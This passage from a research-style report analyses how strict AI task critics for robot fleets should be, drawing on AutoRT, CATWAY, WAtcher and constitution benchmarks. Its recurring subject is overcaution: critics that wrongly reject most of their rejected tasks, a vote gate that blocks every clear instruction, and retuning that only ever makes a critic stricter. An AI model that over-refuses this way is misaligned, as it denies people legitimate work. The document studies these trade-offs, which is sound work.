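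The researchers then added one refusal example for every harmless demonstration. In each example, the robot receives a hazardous instruction, begins to approach, and returns to its resting position before doing any harm. Software generated these recordings, so nobody had to carry out a dangerous task.

| Training data for the real robot | Harmless tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
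| Harmless tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Harmless tasks and refusal examples | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Average success on harmless tasks held steady, but success fell from 89% to 83% on the harmless handover task and rose from 37% to 55% in the cigarette-disposal family. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly where the two versions of a task were easy to confuse, such as handing a baby something suitable or unsuitable. The harmless tests used the tasks from training, so they don't show whether the robot would refuse other harmless requests that resemble a hazard.

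A fleet's critic could supply instructions for such examples, because each task it rejects is supposedly one the robot shouldn't do. But in AutoRT's ordinary scenes, 28 of the 45 rejected tasks were acceptable. Training on all 45 as refusals would teach the robot to refuse harmless tasks as the critic did, so someone would have to check the rejections first.

The alternative is to screen requests again when the robot is in use. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model do this in simulation. With both the instruction and the image, it caught 83% of the hazardous scenarios and wrongly stopped 14% of the harmless ones. With the instruction alone, it caught 92% and wrongly stopped 25%.

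Robot models also need more than harmless data to learn to avoid collisions. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, trained two models on demonstrations in which obstacles were present but never blocked the way. When an obstacle did block the way, both models hit it in every trial. A filter that corrected the arm's movements stopped the collisions, but one of the models, π0.5, then finished only 5% of its tasks because the corrections pushed the arm into positions that its training demonstrations had not covered.

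With the same number of demonstrations but more varied paths, π0.5 coped better with the safety filter and finished between 65% and 90% of trials without a collision. The filter was still necessary. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for one of the tasks, the policies trained on varied paths collided in 20% to 35% of trials.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have varied the strictness of a task critic and then measured the performance of the policy trained on the resulting data. The closest work removes finished demonstrations instead of proposed tasks. As *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) removed more of the poorest demonstrations, the average quality of the data set rose steadily, but one widely used type of policy performed worse on two of three tasks.

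A direct test would need at least four versions of the same fleet:

- People screen every proposal, with no critic.
- A lax critic screens the proposals.
- A strict critic screens them.
- A random filter rejects acceptable tasks at the strict critic's rate.

In all four versions, people would also check the remaining tasks for hazards, unless the whole experiment ran in simulation. Each fleet would visit the same scenes and collect the same number of episodes. The random filter is the most important part of the design because it would reject as many tasks as the strict critic but spread the rejections evenly. A difference between the two trained policies would therefore come from which tasks were rejected rather than how many.

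The researchers would then train the same model several times on each data set and test it on three groups of tasks: those the strict critic usually accepts, harmless ones it usually rejects, and hazardous ones. The first two groups would measure the loss of ability, and the third would show whether a stricter critic produces a safer robot or only a less able one.

Average success would be a poor test for this damage. Suppose losing a category lowers success on it from 55% to 26%, as in the one-arm results from Wilcox and colleagues, and the category makes up 12% of the test. Average success would fall by only about 3.5 points, and detecting that drop with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take roughly 3,200 trials per policy. Testing only the missing category would take about 40 trials per policy, before allowing for differences between training runs.

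The fleet would also have to keep records of rejected tasks, which most projects have no reason to keep. *Physical AI* recommends storing the inputs, raw outputs, filtered commands and reset method for each autonomous episode. A rejected task never becomes an episode, so its text, its scene and the critic's reason would need a separate log.

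## How strict should a critic be?

A critic for data collection should usually be stricter than one for a robot that serves people, because a fleet can replace a rejected task with another from the same list. How much stricter it should be depends mostly on how much harm a hazard would still cause despite later safeguards.

Ahn and colleagues wrote that "over-rejecting tasks is better than under-rejecting them", but they didn't specify how much over-rejection is acceptable. Even a critic that rejects everything would satisfy this preference. Their own critic didn't follow it very closely. In its prompt, the model's role was to "perform as many useful tasks" as it could around the office, and in the audit the critic missed nearly half of the unacceptable tasks.

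### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a critic can estimate *p*, the probability that a proposed task is hazardous. Let *c* be the cost of rejecting a good task and *H* the cost of a hazard that goes ahead. Running the task has an expected cost of *pH*. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because rejecting a hazardous task loses nothing. Running the task is therefore cheaper when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

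*p* < *c* / (*c* + *H*)

*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for telling rare cases from common ones, gives a limit of the same form for problems where we know how bad each error is. If both errors are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If over-rejection is the lesser error, *H* is larger than *c*, but that only tells us the limit is somewhere below 50%.

In data collection, the loss *c* from a refusal is small because the robot can do another task instead. A person who asks a robot for tea and is refused goes without tea, but a fleet that loses one sponge task loses only the difference in value between that task and its replacement.

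That difference is larger for kinds of tasks missing from the data, so a fleet operator could reasonably set a higher limit for those tasks, as long as the hazard is no worse.

Suppose a lost task costs $2 and a hazard costs $20,000 (both figures are invented). The critic should then reject any task whose probability of being hazardous is above 2/20,002, or about 1 in 10,000.

There is reason to doubt that a critic can distinguish a risk of 0.0001 from one of 0.001. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts when the scoring included extreme outcomes, although the usual scoring at a single cutoff showed the opposite. Neither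 paper tested robot critics.

If later safeguards stop 99% of the hazards that the critic misses, the expected cost of a miss falls from $20,000 to $200, and the limit rises to 2/202, or about 0.01. A model might plausibly achieve that precision.

The 99% catch rate is an assumption, like the dollar figures. AutoRT's teleoperators caught all 14 misses in the audit, but that result is also consistent with a true rate as low as 78%, which would put the limit at about 0.0005. The teleoperators also reviewed only the tasks they were going to demonstrate themselves. A fleet could therefore justify a laxer critic for teleoperation than for robots acting on their own.

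### What would AutoRT's errors have to cost?

The audit counts allow a test of Ahn and colleagues' preference without probabilities. The critic rejected 28 good tasks and caught 17 bad ones, so it broke even if letting one bad task through is as bad as losing about 1.6 good ones.

Using AutoRT's critic was probably better than using none, unless the 28 lost tasks were unusually valuable. Accepting even a harmless bad task, such as an impossible one, can waste a robot's whole turn, whereas wrongly rejecting a good task usually just changes which task the robot attempts.

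A stricter critic might have been better still, but that is harder to judge. The strictest critic would have rejected everything, catching the other 14 bad tasks and losing the other 200 good ones. That would be worthwhile if a miss did more harm than losing about 14 good tasks. In the illustration above, a miss is as bad as losing 10,000 tasks, or 100 with the safeguards, so by this arithmetic shutting the fleet down seems better.

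That conclusion doesn't follow. Some of the 14 missed tasks may have been impossible rather than dangerous, which would make the average cost of a miss much lower. Also, a lost task costs only $2 as long as the robot has another task to do. If the critic rejects every task, the fleet collects no data, so each rejected task costs much more.

Most real choices lie between these extremes, and the number of safe proposals lost to extra strictness varies a great deal. AutoRT's experiment in hazardous scenes gives two examples. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) gives another from a simulated pushing task, in which a gate checks planned movements for risk. After recalibration, the gate detected 3 of 5 hazards instead of none, but it wrongly rejected 18 of 246 safe plans instead of 3.

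| Change | Extra good tasks or plans rejected | Extra bad ones rejected | Good ones lost per bad one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT, hazardous scenes: add the rules to the critic's prompt | 1 | 8 | 0.1 |
| AutoRT, ordinary scenes: use the critic instead of none | 28 | 17 | 1.6 |
| AutoRT, hazardous scenes: use a critic without rules instead of none | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| *Risk-Triggered Search*: recalibrate the gate | 15 | 3 | 5 |
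| AutoRT, ordinary scenes: reject everything instead of using the critic | 200 | 14 | 14 |

The counts are small and the settings differ, so the exact ratios mean little. But giving the critic relevant rules lost far fewer good tasks for each bad task caught than making it reject more tasks overall. An operator who wants more safety should look for that kind of improvement before lowering the rejection threshold.

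### The price of each further step

When a critic has a numerical threshold, each step towards strictness tends to have a greater downside than the last. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *WAtcher* for a critic that judges movements rather than tasks. The robot's own model predicts what the scene will look like after the next second or so of motion, and a small network scores the risk. If the score reaches the threshold, the robot retreats and plans again. The team tried three thresholds over 160 simulated trials.

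| Risk score that triggers a retreat | Movements rejected | Trials with a hazard | Retreat time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 s |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 avoided seven hazardous trials and added about 18 seconds of retreating for each one avoided. Lowering it again to 0.30 avoided four more, at about 56 seconds each. The hazards were mostly collisions and dropped objects, so an operator might well accept 18 seconds of retreating to avoid one, but not 56. If a hazard could injure someone, avoiding it would be well worth 56 seconds.

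At the middle threshold, 161 of the 208 rejections (77%) were false alarms, but each false alarm delayed the robot by an average of 1.4 seconds, and the robot completed slightly more tasks with the critic than without it. Here over-rejecting was better than under-rejecting. The case for over-rejecting is weaker for a task critic, because WAtcher's robot retreats and then continues with the same task, while a task that AutoRT's critic rejects never enters the data.

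### CATWAY: execute, ask or refuse

The threshold *c*/(*c* + *H*) assumes that a critic can only accept or reject. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds the option of asking a person. It presents a gate that decides what a robot should do, given an instruction and a description of the scene. Derner designed the gate for robots that take instructions from people, not for data collection, but the paper shows in detail how to derive a critic's strictness from how bad each kind of error is.

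CATWAY sorts instructions into four conditions:

- **Clear.** The robot can carry out the instruction, the rules allow it, and it has one sensible reading.
- **Ambiguous.** Different readings would lead to different actions, as with "put a bolt in tray 1" where there are three types of bolt.
- **Infeasible.** The robot lacks an object, a location or an ability that it needs.
- **Unsafe.** The instruction breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it.

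The right response is to execute a clear instruction, ask about an ambiguous one and refuse the other two. Derner assigned a loss to every combination of action and condition. The losses reflect a preference about which mistakes are worse, and an operator can change them.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
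| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each condition, multiplies the probabilities by the losses in each row, and takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose it estimates that an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 4% ambiguous, 2% infeasible and 4% unsafe. Executing has an expected loss of 0.04 × 5 + 0.02 × 3 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.06, compared with 1.00 for asking and 3.72 for refusing, so the robot asks. If the instruction were 92% likely to be clear and 2% likely to be unsafe, the expected loss of executing would fall to 0.66, and the robot would execute it.

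In general, CATWAY executes an instruction only when

*p*(clear) > 5 *p*(ambiguous) + 2 *p*(infeasible) + 18 *p*(unsafe)

and refuses when 4 *p*(infeasible) + 5 *p*(unsafe) is greater than 3. Otherwise it asks. The thresholds are easiest to compare when an instruction is either clear or in one other condition.

| The other possible condition | Execute if the chance of "clear" is above | Refuse if it is below |
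|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 83% | never |
| Infeasible | 67% | 25% |
| Unsafe | 95% | 40% |

CATWAY will run a task that has a 30% chance of being impossible, but not one that has a 6% chance of being unsafe. AutoRT can't make this distinction because it uses a single "reject" label for both kinds of task.

The option to ask also makes the robot more careful. With the same losses and no questions allowed, the robot would execute instructions with up to a 17% chance of being unsafe, because its only alternative would be to refuse, at a loss of 4. Raising the loss for unsafe execution makes CATWAY ask more often but doesn't change when it refuses.

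### How well did CATWAY work?

To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times, then score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in an eleventh answer. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the ten votes and three scores into four probabilities. Derner fitted it on 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for every test.

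The tests covered six configurations, using three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The mean losses per instruction were as follows.

| Method | Household | Factory cell and delivery robot | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Agent with no gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
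| Prompt that asks for an action | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, even after a scripted user insisted. With so few instructions, the true rate of unsafe execution for one configuration could still be as high as 2.1%, so this result can't confirm a limit anywhere near 0.01%.

The other methods rarely executed unsafe instructions either. Across all six configurations, the prompt that states the losses led to 4 unsafe executions in 852 first decisions, and the other two methods led to 3 and 1. CATWAY's lower loss therefore came almost entirely from handling the other three conditions better. It also benefited from labelled examples, which the three alternatives lacked. Two simpler gates fitted on the same examples did about as well as CATWAY outside the household tests.

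Because of its caution, CATWAY executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the prompt that asks for an action. A user can get many of the others done by answering a question, but a fleet that gathers its own tasks has no user. Its robots would have to ask a supervisor, who may be watching eight of them.

Rejecting a good task loses at most *c*, so a fleet's critic should ask a supervisor about a doubtful task only if the time needed to answer is worth no more than *c*. When plenty of sponge tasks are available, the critic should reject a doubtful one without asking. The supervisor's time would be better spent on doubtful tasks from categories that the data lacks.

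### How a vote can block every task

Derner also tested a gate that used only the ten votes, without the three scores. In two of the six configurations, Claude Haiku and Gemma without reasoning, it executed none of the clear instructions.

The cause was how the gate turned votes into probabilities. Ten identical votes don't prove that the model is right, so the gate adds a small number ν to the count for each condition. If *n* of the ten votes name a condition, its probability is

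(*n* + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

When all ten votes are for "clear", each of the other conditions still gets a probability of ν/(10 + 4ν). The expected loss is then 28ν/(10 + 4ν) for executing and 1 for asking. The gate therefore executes only if 28ν < 10 + 4ν, or when ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417).

Derner fitted ν to the household examples and got 0.562 for Haiku and 0.447 for Gemma, both above the limit. Ten out of ten votes for "clear" is the strongest evidence such a gate can get, so if that isn't enough, no other vote count will be.

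Caution with Gemma was defensible in the household tests, where 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the factory and delivery tests, all 42 such votes were right, so the gate asked 42 needless questions. A slightly lower ν of 0.398 would have cut Gemma's mean loss there from 0.271 to 0.039. The full version of CATWAY avoids this sharp change in loss because the three scores can separate two instructions that both received ten votes.

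A fleet operator could easily build the same fault into a critic by running it ten times and counting the rejections. Even for the model with the lowest fitted ν, 0.063, a unanimous "clear" vote left a 0.6% chance that the instruction was unsafe. That exceeds the illustrative limit of 0.0001 (0.01%), so a critic using those probabilities would reject every task.

### Capping the miss rate instead

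Some people would object to assigning a value to *H* at all because, if the hazard is an injury, the threshold implies that enough data could make up for harm to a person. The main alternative is to set a maximum acceptable miss rate, then choose the critic that rejects the fewest good tasks without exceeding it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the two statisticians who designed hypothesis tests this way.

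There are practical as well as moral reasons to cap the share of hazardous tasks that a critic lets through instead of putting a price on each one. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) points out that in medical screening, some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to price precisely. A fleet operator has the same difficulty with a cut hand, and may find it easier to defend "at most 1% of hazardous tasks get through" than "$20,000 per hazard".

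Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, show how to set such a cap for software agents that operate phones. One model scores the risk of each action. The team takes a set of *n* labelled actions and finds the highest risk threshold at which

(harmful actions accepted + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the cap. With 999 labelled actions and a cap of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. This method, conformal risk control, keeps the expected rate of harm under the cap even if the risk scores are badly calibrated. That is a real advantage over the cost threshold, which needs accurate probabilities.

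The guarantee assumes that future actions resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful for robots that keep entering new rooms. It also holds only on average. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), which applies the same method to damaged robots choosing routes, notes that the observed loss after any one calibration can exceed the cap.

An operator also has to specify what the cap is a percentage of. Feng and colleagues' formula counts harmful accepted actions as a share of all proposed actions. AutoRT's 14 misses were 5% of all proposals but 45% of the unacceptable ones. If only 1% of a fleet's proposals were hazardous, a critic that accepted everything would meet a 1% cap measured against all proposals and still miss every hazard.

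The usual reply to the moral case is that any cap above zero already trades misses against lost tasks. Suppose that tightening a cap would prevent one more miss a year but make the fleet lose 5,000 good tasks worth $2 each. An operator who leaves the cap where it is has decided, in effect, that preventing the miss isn't worth $10,000. Only a cap of zero avoids this trade, and with an imperfect critic a fleet can guarantee zero misses only by rejecting every task.

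Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, give the mathematical version of this reply. To minimise false rejections while keeping the miss rate *M* at or below α, one can minimise

false-rejection rate + λ(*M* − α)

for a suitable λ. Under a condition called strong duality, which holds in many cases, the two problems have the same solution. The number λ works as a price on misses, so each cap corresponds to some ratio of costs, whether or not anyone calculates it.

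The two rules work differently in practice, even though the reply's arithmetic is correct. If a deadline makes each task worth $20 instead of $2, the cost threshold rises about tenfold and the critic lets more hazards through. The people working near the robots bear that extra risk, while the laboratory gets the data. A cap on the miss rate doesn't change with the value of a task, which is a good reason to prefer one for injuries.

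A cap on misses can also be too lax. A critic that minimises false rejections will use its whole allowance of misses, even when the fleet has so many spare tasks that stricter screening would lose almost nothing. A critic using the cost threshold would reject more tasks in that case.

An operator can combine the two by capping the risk of injury and applying the loss-based threshold within that cap. Derner tried something similar, adding a rule to CATWAY that blocked execution above a probability of danger chosen to let through at most 2% of the unsafe household examples. The rule hardly changed the mean loss in cross-validation (0.252 with it and 0.251 without), probably because a loss of 20 for unsafe execution had already made CATWAY very cautious. A cap would matter more for an operator who had set that loss too low.

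For a fleet like AutoRT's, the cap would apply to tasks that could hurt someone, and the cost threshold to tasks that could only break a cup or waste a turn. The critic would first need separate labels for the two kinds of task.

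## How do developers tune strictness and check the setting?

Developers can make a critic stricter or laxer by rewriting its rules or changing the threshold on a risk score. They can also send doubtful tasks to a person, ask for a safer version of a task, or make the workplace safe enough that the critic matters less. No developer appears to have published an account of retuning a task critic on a working fleet, so the evidence for these methods comes mostly from benchmarks, simulations and other kinds of safety check.

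### Rewriting the rules

The simplest way to change AutoRT's strictness is to edit its constitution. The 2025 Google DeepMind study *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* automated both writing and editing constitutions. A vision-language model looked at pictures of ordinary homes and offices and proposed adding a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. An image generator added the hazard to the picture, and the vision-language model wrote instructions for the new scene and rules against carrying out the harmful ones.

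The researchers then improved the rules in a loop:

1. A language model takes a rule and invents a situation in which the rule breaks down.
2. The model writes an amendment that handles the situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no further situation of this kind.

A robot surgeon following Asimov's first law could refuse a life-saving operation. Amending the law to include minimising harm may allow the surgeon to operate. This amendment makes the law less strict, but others could make a rule stricter.

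Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of instructions that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched the labels 83.6% of the time with no constitution and 85.1% with Asimov's laws. The highest accuracy in the main comparison, 88.8%, came from a two-line constitution built around the idea of a good person and amended once. Amending other constitutions had mixed effects.

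| Constitution | Not amended | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Two lines about what most humans would do | 85.0% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 86.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 80.6% | 86.2% | 87.7% |

After ten rounds, the 128-rule set scored 87.7% but had grown to about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A critic would have to read all of it for every check, and few people could review it. Long constitutions held up better, though, when the prompt told the model to swap good and bad. Under that prompt, the 128-rule set scored 80.9%, against 61.3% for the two lines about a good person. A fleet operator who controls the prompts needs that protection less.

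Most score differences between constitutions are small. The benchmark has 1,140 human labels, so a score near 85% has a margin of error of about ±2 points if every label counts equally. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, and with so many, the top score will partly reflect luck. They point out that the model without a constitution was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable.

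### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy doesn't separate false rejections from misses, so it can't show whether an amendment made a critic stricter or laxer. Suppose a test has 50 acceptable tasks and 50 unacceptable ones. A strict critic catches every unacceptable task but rejects 15 acceptable ones. A lax critic rejects no acceptable tasks but misses 15 unacceptable ones. Both score 85%. In a fleet where 88 of every 100 proposals are acceptable, the strict critic would reject about 26 of those 88, while the lax one would reject none of them and approve about 4 of the 12 unacceptable proposals.

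Tuning for accuracy could lead an operator to switch the critic off. In AutoRT's audit of ordinary scenes, the critic judged 217 of 259 tasks correctly (84%). Accepting every task would have been right 88% of the time, because so few were unacceptable. An operator should therefore record both the share of acceptable tasks rejected and the share of unacceptable tasks accepted, before and after every change to the rules.

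### Narrower rules and safer edits

One promising edit is to make a ban conditional. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a guardrail that generates conditional rules. For example, it forbids touching a person only while the robot is holding a knife. In one simulated test, RuleGraph completed all 40 harmless instructions, though with so few trials the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 9%.

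Conditional rules need information about the scene. RuleGraph receives a complete description of its simulated world, while AutoRT's critic receives only a line of text.

Automatic editing can also make rules too strict. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) used language models to refine rules for part of a self-driving system. Some models wrote overly conservative rules that might fit only the data already observed.

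*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests edits to its rules before adopting them. It runs a set of validation tasks three times with the old rules and three times with the new ones, and adopts the new rules only if the robot passes at least three more episodes and is no less safe. Developers could use a similar test for a fleet's constitution, requiring an edit to recover a minimum number of acceptable tasks without raising the number of misses.

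### Moving a threshold on a score

AutoRT's critic returns only a label, but the agent that Sermanet and colleagues tested over video calls also produced a violation score. It answered whether an instruction violated the constitution with "True" or "False", and the score came from the probabilities that the model gave those two words. A simple version of such a score is

P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

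Calibration then adjusts the scores so that, for instance, about 70% of the instructions scored at 70% really are violations. Using a knife on a hand scored 92%. Sermanet and colleagues used the score as a measure of confidence, but an operator could also use it to set strictness. Lowering the rejection threshold from 50% to 20% would make the critic stricter without changing the rules. This works only with a model that exposes its word probabilities.

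An operator needs labelled tasks and a target to choose the threshold. Feng and colleagues' method for phone agents starts from a cap on harmful actions, while *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for software agents, starts from one on false alarms. It finds the highest risk score in each of several runs known to be safe, then sets a threshold that few of those scores exceed.

The same method could work for a robot critic that gives each task one score. For example, with 99 acceptable tasks and a 5% cap on false rejections, the operator sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 95th. If new tasks resemble the old ones, an acceptable task then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold.

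This cap protects the task yield but doesn't limit misses. An operator can calculate a threshold for each cap and compare the two. If meeting the miss cap requires a lower threshold than the false-rejection cap allows, no setting satisfies both. The operator then has to improve the critic, relax a cap or make the scene safer.

*TRACE* (2026) gives one of the fuller public accounts of choosing a threshold, though for a gate that reduces collisions while an agent follows a moving target. The researchers ranked 30,207 recorded moments by predicted risk and shortlisted thresholds that would trigger the gate in a few percent of steps. They then tried values from 0.50 to 0.90, searched more finely around the bend in the trigger-rate curve, and settled on 0.868. The gate improved all three main measures in the original evaluation, but its gains over the ungated policy did not reproduce in a concurrent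 evaluation. A threshold can easily overfit one data set, so an operator should choose it on one set of tasks and test it on another.

### Asking a person

A critic that can ask as well as approve or refuse, like CATWAY, has one setting for how much doubt leads to a question and another for how much leads to a refusal. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a small model to decide whether a software agent should execute, ask or refuse. Derner points out that its developers set the boundary with a single manual threshold. Such a threshold isn't directly based on how serious each kind of error is.

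Models differ in how well they recognise when to request human help. A benchmark that Google DeepMind announced in July 2026 tests whether a robot's reasoning model can predict that a task is possible, refuse unsafe commands and request help when uncertain. For a data-collection fleet, such a test would also need to count unnecessary requests, because each one takes up a supervisor's time.

Robots collecting data can wait for a decision on a doubtful task more easily than robots that serve people. The robot can put the task in a queue and attempt another from its list. A person could review the queue once a day and approve tasks for later visits to similar scenes. These decisions would also provide labels for an audit, but the audit would still need a random sample, because the queue contains only doubtful tasks.

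### Asking for a safer version

A critic can also help repair a task. When the agent in the constitution study found a violation, it cited the relevant rule and suggested a fix, such as taking the hand off the board in the knife example. In AutoRT, a repaired task could return to the critic as a new proposal.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests robot models on a wider range of responses. A model can refuse, ask a clarifying question, or carry out the task under stated constraints. In tests that follow a task over time, it can also recover from a failure or escalate to a person. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that identifies the specific hazard as well as flagging it, so that the planning model can propose a safer next action without having to guess what to change.

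RuleGraph keeps the harmless part of an instruction. Taheri and colleagues tested it on 97 long instructions, most of which hid one harmful request among several harmless ones. RuleGraph handled 84% correctly, which usually meant completing all the harmless parts and none of the harmful ones. Three other guardrails handled between 16% and 20% correctly. One instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The guardrail SafePlan rejected the whole instruction, while RuleGraph moved the mitt and left the oven off.

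The gain would probably be smaller in a fleet like AutoRT's, because its proposals are mostly single actions with little to salvage and nobody is trying to trick the robot. Repairs can also hide a loss of diversity. If a critic keeps turning "cut the string" into "move the string", the fleet records plenty of episodes with string but none with cutting. Developers should log the original proposal beside the repaired one.

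### Making the workplace safer

A critic can be less strict when other measures prevent its misses from causing harm. Ahn and colleagues list several such measures for AutoRT, many of them standard in robotics laboratories. They did not test the measures separately, so the right-hand column below is based on reasoning rather than data.

| AutoRT's safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
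| The robot pauses when the force on a joint passes a threshold | A light touch with a blade may not reach the threshold |
| Each robot has a physical stop button | Somebody has to notice the danger in time |
| A supervisor keeps every robot in sight, unless the workspace is barricaded | One person may be watching as many as eight robots |
| Each robot stays inside a set driving area | Hazards can be inside the area too |
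| Staff remove unsafe objects beforehand | People bring new objects into an office every day |
| The teleoperator checks each task before demonstrating it | Nobody makes this check for the scripted routine or RT-2 |

Removing hazards can reduce missed unacceptable tasks as much as improving the critic. In the audit of ordinary scenes, the critic missed 14 of 31 unacceptable tasks. If removing hazards from the rooms had halved the number of unacceptable proposals, the critic would have missed about 7, the same improvement as raising its recall from 55% to 77%. But removing scissors from the building also removes them from the data, as a rule against them would. Limits on force or position, such as PlayWorld's workspace limits, don't exclude any kind of object.

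Pausing the robot is another alternative to rejecting the task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. If the robot paused reliably, the chance of somebody walking past would be a weaker reason for a critic to reject a task.

An operator can estimate how much protection the other safeguards provide by recording two rates, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared guardrails. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe instructions that the guardrail never stops, and the hazard success rate is the share that end in harm. The hazard success rate is usually lower because robots often fail at what they attempt, but that part of the protection disappears as robots improve. AutoRT's robots failed at about 77% of their tasks, so a more capable policy could complete many more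 of the hazardous tasks that a critic missed.

### Fixed task lists

Developers can avoid needing a task critic by having people choose the tasks in advance. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 56 Toyota robots at eight sites, which human operators used to record more than 80,000 hours of data. The operators steer the robots through templates that each name a task and fix its steps. People can judge the safety of a template once, before any robot runs it, and the paper describes no safety critic. The checks it describes are for data-quality problems, such as missing camera frames or unusual durations, and staff also inspect random samples by eye.

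The templates include heating food in a microwave, making coffee, and a 21-step dishwasher routine. AutoRT's rule on electrical objects would forbid all three if the critic applied it literally. People who know the machine and the procedure can approve a particular use of a microwave without approving every task that involves electricity.

A fixed task list reduces variety. The AIRoA fleet recorded 2.47 million task executions under 1,432 task names, or about 1,700 per name, while AutoRT recorded about 12 episodes for each of its 6,650 distinct instructions. The comparison is rough because an AIRoA task can contain many steps, and the operators also varied the lighting and the positions of objects. A fixed list also relies on the scene being as expected. A safe template for stocking a shelf can become dangerous if a child reaches in. In the AIRoA fleet, a human operator controlled the robot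 throughout and could react.

### Feedback that only makes a critic stricter

The AutoRT paper comes closest to describing how developers might retune a fleet's critic. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the teleoperators' refusals of the 14 missed tasks could provide data for improving the system's judgement, but they don't report trying this or compare the critic's error rates before and after a change. Their edits to Asimov's laws were design choices, and they report no measurements of the effect.

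A critic retuned only on teleoperators' refusals would tend to become stricter each time, because every refusal is evidence that the critic approved a task it should have rejected. Teleoperators never see the tasks it wrongly rejects, so nobody complains about them. Somebody has to review the rejected tasks to find out when the critic has become too strict.

### An audit of both kinds of error

An audit of a fleet's critic could follow these steps:

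1. **Log every proposal.** Keep the task, the scene image and description, the verdict, the reason and any rule cited, with the versions of the model, prompt and constitution.
2. **Sample accepted and rejected tasks separately.** Draw both samples at random.
3. **Have people label them without seeing the verdict.** Ask whether the task is dangerous, whether the robot can do it, and whether it breaks a written rule.
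4. **Break down the errors.** Count them by rule, collect policy and kind of object.
5. **Repeat the audit after each change** to the models, the rules or the robot.

The labels matter because a count of rejections doesn't show how many were mistakes. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) studied a system that decides which updates to a robot's skills to allow. The researchers declined to call its rejection rate a false-positive rate because they had not labelled whether the rejected updates were better than the skills they would have replaced.

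Asking about danger, feasibility and the written rules separately also helps an operator choose a remedy.

| What labellers find about a rejected task | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Harmless, feasible and allowed by the rules | Better worked examples or a better model |
| Harmless and feasible, but forbidden by a rule | A narrower rule |
| Harmless, but impossible for this robot | None, until the hardware or policy changes |
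| Dangerous | None, since the rejection was correct |

The breakdown by rule depends on the critic's stated reasons, and a model may cite a rule that didn't affect its decision. An operator can check by deleting one rule from the prompt and running the logged tasks through the critic again. If the critic still rejects the harmless tasks, that rule wasn't the cause.

The log should also record what happened after a task passed. *Physical AI* recommends distinguishing a policy that gives up, an intervention by the safety system, a human emergency stop and an equipment failure. Otherwise, a stop that prevented an injury could look the same in the log as a flat battery.

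### Turning the samples into error rates

Because accepted and rejected tasks are sampled separately, an operator has to weight each sample by the size of its group. Suppose a critic screens 10,000 proposals and rejects 1,700. Labellers find that 62% of the sampled rejections were acceptable and 6.5% of the sampled acceptances were unacceptable. Both shares are close to those in AutoRT's audit.

- **False rejections:** 62% of 1,700 is about 1,050.
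- **Acceptable tasks accepted:** 93.5% of 8,300 is about 7,760.
- **False-rejection rate:** 1,050 / (1,050 + 7,760) is about 12%.

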